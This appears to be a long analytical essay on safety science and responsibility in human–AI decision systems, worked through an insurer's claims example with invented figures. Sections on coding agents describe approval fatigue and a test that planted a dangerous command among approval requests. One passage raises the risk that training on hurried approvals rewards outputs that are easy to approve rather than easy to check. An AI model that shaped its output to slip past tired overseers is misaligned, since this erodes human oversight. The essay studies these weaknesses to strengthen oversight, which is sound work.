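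The hospital's managers are controllers too, since they set staffing levels and the time allowed for triage. Suppose they receive a weekly report on waiting times that omits how many low-priority patients deteriorated while waiting. They could cut triage from five minutes to three and see only that the queue got shorter. A second requirement would be to include the number of patients who deteriorated in the report. An analysis that covered only the nurse's screen would not identify this requirement.

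Requirements can create new hazards. A nurse with 20 people waiting might type in a typical oxygen value just to get a score. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar workaround among Australian train drivers. An inquiry into the fatal crash at Waterfall found that some drivers, though not the one in that crash, had used a flagpole to wedge in place a foot pedal meant to stop the train if the driver collapsed. Analysts are therefore supposed to repeat STPA on the changed design, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly where lives are at stake.

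Researchers have begun to apply STPA to real AI systems. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three, including a Dutch model that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. They found it helped them connect a possible harm to the people able to prevent it, but they did not test whether it reduced harm. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, analysed doctors working with diagnostic AI. One of their hazards is a doctor relying too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the doctor must not do so. On its own, that constraint takes the person approach, because it only requires the doctor to avoid the error. They also derived guidelines for the doctor's screen, such as showing when different explanations of the AI's output disagree. But they excluded data quality and algorithmic faults,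 so an analysis with the same scope could miss the filled-in oxygen reading.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In response to Perrow's pessimism, a group of researchers, mostly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied organisations that seemed to manage dangerous technology well. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In Reason's summary, such organisations expect errors, rehearse failures and, in an emergency, hand control to the experts on the spot. A hospital that copied them might let any triage nurse switch off the scoring when the results look wrong, without first finding a manager.

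Leveson and colleagues think that both sides misread the evidence. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, where he expected accidents to be common. Yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He put manufacturing among the safer systems, although oil refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, his coupling ratings would tend to match accident rates whether or not tight coupling causes accidents.

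The objection to the high-reliability researchers is that the organisations they studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when commanders could delay flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues add that safety was the main goal of such operations, whereas most organisations exist to do something else. An insurer that makes money by handling claims cheaply cannot simply adopt the priorities of an aircraft carrier on a training exercise.

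They also object to how one of the researchers, Karlene Roberts, identified high-reliability organisations. She asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and looked for an answer in the tens of thousands. The rate of failure is a much better measure. If we counted wrongful refusals her way, an insurer that wrongly refused 1,000 of 100,000 claims would have avoided failure 99,000 times.

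Leveson's group seems to have the stronger argument, because designers partly control how tightly a system is coupled. They can also limit the harm from accidents they failed to predict. A shipowner can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink, and the insurer's 14 days of continued payments would offer similar protection. Perrow's weaker claim still holds, because nobody can foresee every interaction in a complex system and loose coupling costs money. But if an insurer decides that 14 extra days of payments are too expensive, the resulting harm is unavoidable only within the limit it set on what it would spend.

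### Dominoes and cheese

Leveson disputes Reason's account of how weaknesses combine. In the 1930s, H. W. Heinrich drew an accident as a row of five dominoes: a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act, the accident and the injury. Leveson called Reason's Swiss cheese model another version of the dominoes (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). She objected that it assumes independent barriers and holes that line up partly by chance, and that it makes an operator's unsafe act the final event. A model with those assumptions would poorly describe the three checks that all rely on one summary.

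In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume honouring Reason, Hopkins (2023) replied that one falling domino is enough to knock over the next, whereas when one barrier fails, the next should normally hold. Each failed barrier is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. Reason's fuller 1997 diagram also includes a path from management decisions to an accident that involves no error by front-line staff. Hopkins gives *Challenger* as an example, since its crew did nothing wrong.

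Hopkins is right about the dominoes but less convincing on independence. He accepts that barriers often depend on one another and says this is not a flaw in the model. But a picture of separate slices does not help an investigator find what the slices share, which may be the most important thing to know about AI-assisted decisions.

People who use the Swiss cheese model also understand it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 questionnaire by Thomas Perneger, who selected health professionals comfortable with the model. About half thought the arrow through the holes led to an error, when it is meant to show the path to an accident. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. The model has been very effective in persuading people to look beyond the individual, but it offers much less guidance on what to do next. STPA offers more guidance but takes more work, so a hospital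 might reasonably reserve it for the triage model and use a simpler method for its appointment-booking software.

### Six lessons for AI organisations

Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs argue that organisations building and using AI are repeating mistakes familiar from older disasters. They identify six "unlearned lessons":

| Problem | An earlier case | What it looks like with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger* | Developers treat good scores on tests for bias or toxicity as evidence that a system is safe in use |
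| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Managers reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Companies talk of an "AI race" and ship unfinished products that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Lawyers and publicists handle findings of harm, and managers treat them as risks to reputation |
| Safe components, unsafe system | Chernobyl | Companies add filters or certify a model without examining how people will use the whole system |
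| Kicking the can | Air France flight 447 | A company puts a "human in the loop" and leaves that person liable for the system's errors |

The bank is the most telling example. Its risk department found that a rise in interest rates would lower the value of its bonds and responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI company could do the same by changing a test that its new model had failed.

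Kroll and colleagues illustrate poor risk perception with a model that American healthcare organisations used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a measure of how ill someone was. Less had been spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but failed to see that their choice of measure would cause it. No nurse or doctor checking one patient at a time could easily have detected the pattern.

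The last problem is closest to the claims officer's. A medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job is to catch such errors. Madeleine Elish calls this arrangement a moral crumple zone. Kroll and colleagues contrast it with advice from 1915 that, if safety depends on a worker doing something, factory machines should make it "mechanically necessary" to do that first. The earlier idea of blocking refusals until someone opens the medical attachments applies the same rule to insurance.

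They also describe a practice from large internet companies that could slow the drift Rasmussen described. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. The insurer could similarly agree that if appeals overturn more than 2% of refusals in a month, the daily target falls to 200. Managers would find it harder to dismiss a bad month as normal if they had already agreed what counted as bad.

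The six lessons are a useful list of things to look for, but they are weak evidence of cause because the cases are mostly organisations that had already suffered a disaster or scandal. Plenty of companies rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without anything comparable happening. To know how much rushing raises the risk, we would have to compare how often failures occur in organisations that rush and in similar ones that don't. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that researchers have barely tested whether popular remedies, such as documenting how a model was built, improve safety.

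### How far back to look

Investigators who look for weaknesses in an organisation will nearly always find some. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. Reason conceded that his own model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", but said he had never intended it as that kind of scientific model. Perrow and his opponents have the same difficulty, because someone who reads about a near miss with a nuclear weapon can conclude either that the system was lucky or that its defences worked.

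Medicine adopted Reason's ideas enthusiastically, but Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that healthcare had made only limited progress in reducing preventable harm since a famous 1999 American report on medical error. The ideas may be wrong, or hospitals may have learned the vocabulary but kept the same staffing, and we can't tell which from the overall trend.

Young and colleagues criticise Reason's account of an accident involving the windscreen of a BAC 1-11 airliner, in which the latent failings included poorly labelled stock drawers. Such conditions are often there all along and look dangerous only in hindsight. Hopkins answers that hindsight biases us when we assign blame but helps us prevent the next accident, because it reveals things the participants could not have known. That is a good reply, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to spend the safety budget on relabelling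 drawers.

Reason came to share some of these doubts. He wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Young and colleagues report that he added at two conferences in 2003 that remote factors explain little about any particular accident, are mostly beyond a manager's control, and turn up more often the longer an inquiry lasts. Most importantly, they are also present on days without accidents, so they cannot explain why an accident happened on a particular day. He suggested that researchers might "revisit the individual", including the people whose actions prevent disaster. He still thought finding and removing latent conditions was the best way to make a system safer.

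Young and colleagues go further, citing a Boeing 747 that ran off a wet runway in Bangkok in September 1999. The captain had ordered the first officer to abandon the landing. About four seconds later he pulled back the thrust levers to land after all, without saying so or taking control. Australian investigators followed Reason's model and found deficiencies in the company's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues argue that the captain's "irrational" act precipitated the whole event, and that if one accepts this, none of these latent failures are relevant.

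They are right that the investigators should have concentrated on why he changed his mind. But better training for wet runways could still have helped once he had decided to land, and they themselves say that he was almost certainly tired, which can result from the rosters managers write. One of the authors, John Faulkner, had managed flight safety at Qantas, the airline involved, which is some reason to be cautious about a paper that plays down the company's part.

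Organisations that use AI are better placed than accident investigators to settle such arguments, because they make thousands of similar decisions and keep records of them. Suppose the insurer reviews 10,000 files and finds 100 wrongful refusals. The summary omitted a letter in 70 of those 100, and in 792 of the 9,900 files decided correctly. Files with an omitted letter were therefore wrongly refused about 8% of the time, roughly 25 times the rate of about 0.3% for the others. The omission distinguishes the failures from the correct decisions, so it passes Reason's test. Staff turnover does not pass if it was just as high when the correct decisions were made.

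The comparison could still mislead, for example if claims with many scanned letters are harder to decide anyway. The insurer can check this by fixing the summaries for half the files and seeing whether errors fall. It can also run the substitution test on its own records by checking whether wrongful refusals are spread evenly across officers or come mostly from a few who handle the same kinds of file as everyone else.

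## The case that attention depends on how the work is divided

Suppose the insurer searches its records and finds wrongful refusals spread evenly across its officers. Carelessness would then be a weak explanation, because the company is unlikely to have hired only careless people. Researchers who study people working with machines argue instead that whether someone notices an error depends on which tasks the machine leaves to them, where the relevant information is, and how long they have to look at it. On this view, whoever divides up the work decides much of what the officers pay attention to.

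### What automation leaves to people

The classic version of the argument is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. Their designers automated what they could and left the rest to an operator, who had to watch that the automatic system was working and take over when it wasn't.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, while a beginner overshoots the target and has to correct. After months of watching a machine, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has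 to act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time for that.

Watching the computer is also difficult, because the company installed it to make certain decisions faster than a person can, and using more information. The person cannot check each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Some managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

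Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The same could happen at the insurer. Officers who used to decide 40 files a day know that a claim like the woman's usually includes a specialist's letter, so they may be suspicious of a draft that doesn't mention one. A recruit who has only seen drafts does not know to expect one. The office could therefore run well for a few years and then get worse, even if the software and rules stay the same.

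The paper relies on examples and other people's studies and doesn't measure how much performance suffers. Also, unlike a chemical process, a claims file doesn't change while someone reads it. If the officer's task is impossible, the cause is the insurer's schedule, which the insurer can change.

### A cockpit that remembers

Bainbridge showed how a division of work can use up a person's ability to notice things. In his 1995 study *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins showed how a division of work can also provide that ability.

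An airliner slowing down to land has to extend panels on its wings, called slats and flaps, at the right speeds. If it flies too slowly for the shape of its wings, it can stall and drop. The right speeds depend on its weight, so they differ from flight to flight. A crew could memorise them, but on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 they did something else:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there was little else to do, one pilot read the aircraft's weight from a gauge and found the matching card in a booklet. At 122,000 pounds, the card gave 227 knots as the minimum speed with the wings clean and 128 knots as a landing speed.
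2. That pilot put the card where both could see it and read the speeds aloud.
3. Each pilot slid small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dial.
4. During the descent, the pilots extended the slats and flaps as the needle approached each marker. On final approach, they compared the two dials with each other and with the card.

By the busiest part of the flight, nobody had to recall a number or do a subtraction. One of the markers, called speed bugs, was about ten knots wide at its base, so a pilot could check that the speed was within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle pointed at any part of it. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, using the card, the dials, the spoken words and two people, and that the speed bugs do not improve the pilots' own memories.

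The arrangement also gives the crew several chances to catch a mistake. If a pilot picks the card for the wrong weight, both dials will show the same wrong speeds, much as the insurer's three checks could all rely on one faulty summary. But the card also shows the weight it applies to, and the pilots normally post it a few inches below the gauge that shows the real weight, so they can spot the mismatch at a glance. The claims officer's screen has no similar safeguard, since a summary that omits the letter looks the same as one for a file that never had a letter.

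Hutchins watched crews on more than 100 flights and never saw one fail to set the speeds. He didn't compare them with crews who had no speed bugs, so the study is better evidence of how the arrangement works than of how many errors it prevents. The pilots' care still matters, because somebody has to read the gauge correctly. Hutchins acknowledges that crews sometimes miss such items, occasionally with fatal results.

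Trist studied people and equipment together in coal mines, and Erik Hollnagel and David Woods later did the same for mental work like the pilots'. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983), they contrasted their approach with older work that studied people and machines mainly at a physical level. Their unit of study is the "joint cognitive system". Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, explains that a person using a tool counts as one, and so do two people working together, but a person alone does not.

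The idea changes what the insurer would measure. The number of wrongful refusals the office issues depends partly on how many files the officers have time to study. The insurer could not work out that number by testing the AI system and the officers separately, even if it found that 99% of the system's drafts are right and that the officers catch 90% of the errors in files they study properly.

The analyst also has to decide where the joint system ends, and Baxter says that this depends on the purpose of the analysis. The choice affects who appears to be responsible. An analysis of only the officer and the screen treats the target of 400 drafts as fixed, while an analysis of the whole office includes the manager who set the target and could reverse that decision.

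### Four wrong drafts a day

An example with invented figures shows how much difference the target makes. Suppose an officer has a target of 400 drafts in a 480-minute day, which allows 72 seconds for each. A real check takes six minutes, five to open the attachments and one to compare them with the draft. The officer can then check at most 80 drafts, or one in five, and must approve the other 320 unread or miss the target.

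If 1% of the drafts are wrong, the day's queue contains four errors. On average, 0.8 of them will be among the 80 drafts that get a real check. If the officer spots 90% of the errors in those drafts, the officer catches 0.72 of the four and lets about 3.3 through. Perfect concentration would raise the catch only to 0.8. Five officers sharing the queue could check every draft and, at the same 90% rate, would catch 3.6.

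The calculation assumes that the officer picks the 80 drafts at random, which a good officer would not do. If all four errors are among 100 refusals, an officer who spends the day on refusals will catch about 2.9 of them, four times as many as by picking at random. Individual judgment therefore still matters under an impossible target, but it helps only if something visible separates the risky drafts from the rest.

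An officer could instead skim every draft, spending 72 seconds on each. This would work as well as studying 80 drafts chosen at random if a skim caught 18% of errors. That rate may be hard to reach, because some errors can't be detected without opening the file.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put people in a similar position in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused their effort, such as learning the system's weaknesses and looking for points it had wrongly awarded. The researchers chose the workload and studied only a few people, so the workshops are better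 evidence of how such a job feels than of how well people do it.

### When checking stops being worth it

The officer might also reasonably skip a check that there is time for. Learned Hand's formula needs one more term here, the chance that the check finds the error. A check then pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose a six-minute check costs the insurer $6, including office costs, and finds 90% of errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the check is worth its cost when a wrong decision does more than about $670 of harm ($6 ÷ 0.009). If the developer improves the system until only 0.1% of drafts are wrong, that threshold rises to about $6,700. A check to prevent wrongful refusals that cost the claimant $2,000 each is therefore worth its cost only before the improvement.

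As with the lawyer's citations, better AI makes it more reasonable to skip the check in each ordinary case. Claimants may still be better off, since 0.4 wrong decisions a day get through with the better system and no checking, compared with 3.3 with the worse system and a diligent officer checking at random. But over 250 working days, 0.4 a day adds up to 100 people, and each will find that an officer approved the refusal without opening the file. Anyone who looks at one of those files afterwards will see an obvious letter that a six-minute check would have found. Skipping the check will look negligent, although it was sensible given what the officer knew at the time.

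Under the formula, a refusal that would cost someone $20,000 is still worth a six-minute check at the lower error rate, so an officer who treats it like a $200 claim has made a poor choice. But the formula counts the effects on everyone, whereas checking makes the officer miss targets and the claimant bears the loss from an error. The officer therefore has less reason to check than the formula implies, unless the insurer holds officers accountable for errors, an arrangement that experiments have tested.

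### Watching for something rare

So far the officer has caught 90% of the errors in any file they properly check, but psychologists have reason to doubt that this rate would last.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, overstated the result by writing that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Even in the last half-hour, the volunteers caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. Their task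 also differed from that of a claims officer, who has something new to read every 72 seconds.

The rarity of errors is probably the bigger problem for the officer. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and a trained screener might do better, but the error rate in the example is also 1%. If rarity lowered the officer's detection rate from 90% to 70%, the officer would catch 0.56 errors a day instead of 0.72, and the break-even loss would rise from $670 to about $860.

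A more reliable system therefore makes each check less worthwhile and makes the person less likely to find an error when they do look.

### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken people's own abilities comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors often measure its quality by the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

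*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The study covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

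If the AI caused this drop, about six in every 100 patients examined without it left with a growth that the same doctors would previously have found. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. That would still be bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse.

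The review found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. A trial that follows doctors from a planned starting point could better separate lost skill from a change in patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with doctors at different levels of experience. A single drop in unaided performance in one country is a reason to keep measuring, but it is too little evidence to show that AI generally erodes skill.

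AI researchers have paid the question little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, although those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words.

### Approving what an agent does

The largest body of data on how people check AI from moment to moment comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by taking many steps on their own, such as running commands and changing files. Many agents pause to ask the user to approve certain steps, and a user may see hundreds of these requests in a long session. Users who stop paying close attention to them are said to have "approval fatigue."

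Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that anyone was careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, which is more telling. People who click through commands still object when they see a whole plan, although they may reject a plan as a matter of taste and a command only when it looks dangerous.

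Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids the problem with approval rates. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

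This is close to the substitution test that the insurer could run by slipping one file into 20 officers' queues. About 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, so a developer who did the same on an ordinary day could fairly say that most people in that position would have. However, Anthropic published these figures while promoting the automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and people guarding their own work may be more careful. If the testers who clicked fastest reached 50 requests most often, that could also explain part of the decline over a session.

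How well users review requests depends on what each request shows as well as how many there are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request gave them too little information to judge it. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. The claims officer who approves a summary is in much the same position.

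Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Many people who checked code carefully were evidently less careful about approving actions. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

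Those who blame the individual can find support in the same survey. Wu and colleagues also asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between kinds of work for only 2%, so the person seems to matter a good deal more than the task. But the developers also had different employers and deadlines, and the 28% includes any effects of those differences.

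Organisations can easily misread a long run of approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If officers at the insurer approved 99% of drafts, that rate alone would not show their manager that the drafts were good, because the officers might have approved them without checking.

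### Will people adapt?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines many of these points in an argument about AI agents, which it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on quick signs of quality, such as fluent writing. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.

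The paper adds that the damage can compound. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate later systems. A tired reviewer approves a confident, simple summary more readily than one full of caveats, so the training could favour summaries that are easy to approve over ones that are easy to check. The risk is plausible, but the paper argues from existing research and does not show that this has happened.

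Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. If so, companies that redesign everything around today's findings are solving a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. Second, users already report trouble staying attentive, and one study of essay writing found weaker brain connectivity in people using a language model. Third, agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and some improvements make certain errors worse, such as inventing tools that do not exist.

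The comparison with search engines is the best of these arguments. The reports and the brain study suggest that the effect exists now, which people who raise the objection already accept, but they can't show whether it will last. The point about speed could support either side, because a better agent may also make fewer mistakes that people need to catch.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of how people use the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to stop approving every step and instead step in when something looks wrong. Whether this catches more errors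 is unknown, because the study's figures cover interruptions, not mistakes.

Attention also depends on having something to watch and a way to step in. A developer can see the agent heading in the wrong direction and stop it halfway. The claims officer gets a finished draft, a summary and two buttons, and only a manager can pause the system.

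## Where responsibility goes when many people and a machine share a decision

If the insurer's choices determine how much an officer can notice, some of the responsibility for the missed letter seems to belong to the insurer. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility shifts away from the officer, who it shifts to, and whether some of it ends up with no one. They also use "responsible" in several senses, and an argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

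### Four senses of "responsible"

| Sense | What it requires | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The harm would probably not have happened without this contribution | The drafting system, the officer who approved the refusal, the manager who set the target |
| Being answerable for it | Other people, especially the victim, can rightly demand reasons | The officer, the manager and the developer, but not the software |
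| Being blameworthy | The person fell short of what they owed others and has no adequate excuse | It depends on what each of them knew and could have done |
| Being liable | The law makes a person or company pay or face punishment | Possibly only the insurer, whoever was at fault |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains answerability with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that he owes them an answer. He can simply say that he took care, it happened anyway, and he is sorry. On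 this account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required.

Most philosophers who write about answerability would disagree, because the accident reflects nothing in the driver's judgment that he could defend or change. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. Still, it fits the claims officer well. An officer who opened the attachment and misread a smudged diagnosis may deserve no blame but still owes the woman an explanation. Saying "the system drafted it" would tell her what caused the refusal but give her no reason for it.

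### Too many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the usual test for individual responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. In a large organisation, nearly everyone has a decent excuse. Suppose neither the insurer's scanning contractor nor the developer knew how the other handled scanned letters, the manager who renewed the exception for missing letters had seen no complaints, and the officer had 72 seconds.

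Thompson thinks these excuses are weaker than they look. Even if an investigator finds nobody who caused "wrongful refusals" in general, asking who renewed the exception for missing letters will identify a particular manager. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the fault is common. Any competent manager knows that people in a hurry skip attachments, so the manager did not need to foresee that this officer would miss page 31.

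Thompson believes that the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after investigators have given everyone their share of blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are "too quick" and come mainly from the method used to reach them. Thompson does not think the answer is to hold only the organisation responsible, because that would either blame all its members equally or excuse them all, regardless of what each did.

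The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the role of a few key people was hard to see. Bugs make the problem worse because the developer, the tester and the manager can each say that all software has bugs and this one was bound to happen.

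### The responsibility gap

Thompson assumes that the responsible people exist and are hard to identify. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with some machines there is nobody to find. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.
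3. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can perhaps prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually approach the minimum, but not that the lift will perform well on a given morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are a normal part of its operation.

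Matthias also considers the obvious remedy of having a person check the machine. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to check it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." The insurer has a milder version of this problem, because it bought the drafting system so that officers would not have to read 400 files.

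Step 4 is the weak point. Matthias shows that nobody can predict a particular error, but people are often responsible for risks whose victims they cannot predict. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian he will hit. The insurer cannot tell which four of today's 400 drafts are wrong, but it can know that about four are, and it chose how many officers to employ to look for them. Matthias replies that a statistical fact about a machine's performance is no guarantee against errors, which is true, but we don't usually need a guarantee before holding someone responsible for running a risk. He accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

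A smaller gap remains. Nobody is to blame if the developer tested the system properly, the insurer hired enough officers, the officer read the whole file, and an error still got through because of a fault nobody could reasonably have found. But this also happens without learning machines, as in Matthias's own example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. This may be why the philosopher Peter Königs, whose position Champagne summarises, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is a problem.

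### The person who absorbs the blame

People usually find someone to blame even when it is philosophically unclear who is responsible. Often they blame the nearest operator. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though it protects the technology's reputation rather than the person operating it.

Elish's first example is Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident that also prompted Perrow's theory. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core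 melted.

Elish acknowledges that the operators' decision made the accident much worse. But the designers had left out the indicator that would have shown the operators their mistake, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down despite weeks of trouble with the pipe. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

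Rules can also create a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot takes over and crashes, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

Operators sometimes escape blame, as the technicians who ran the Therac-25 largely did. Elish suggests two reasons. The machine gave them no sign that it had delivered an overdose, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. If Elish is right, the claims officer is most at risk of blame when a refusal makes the news before anyone has examined the software.

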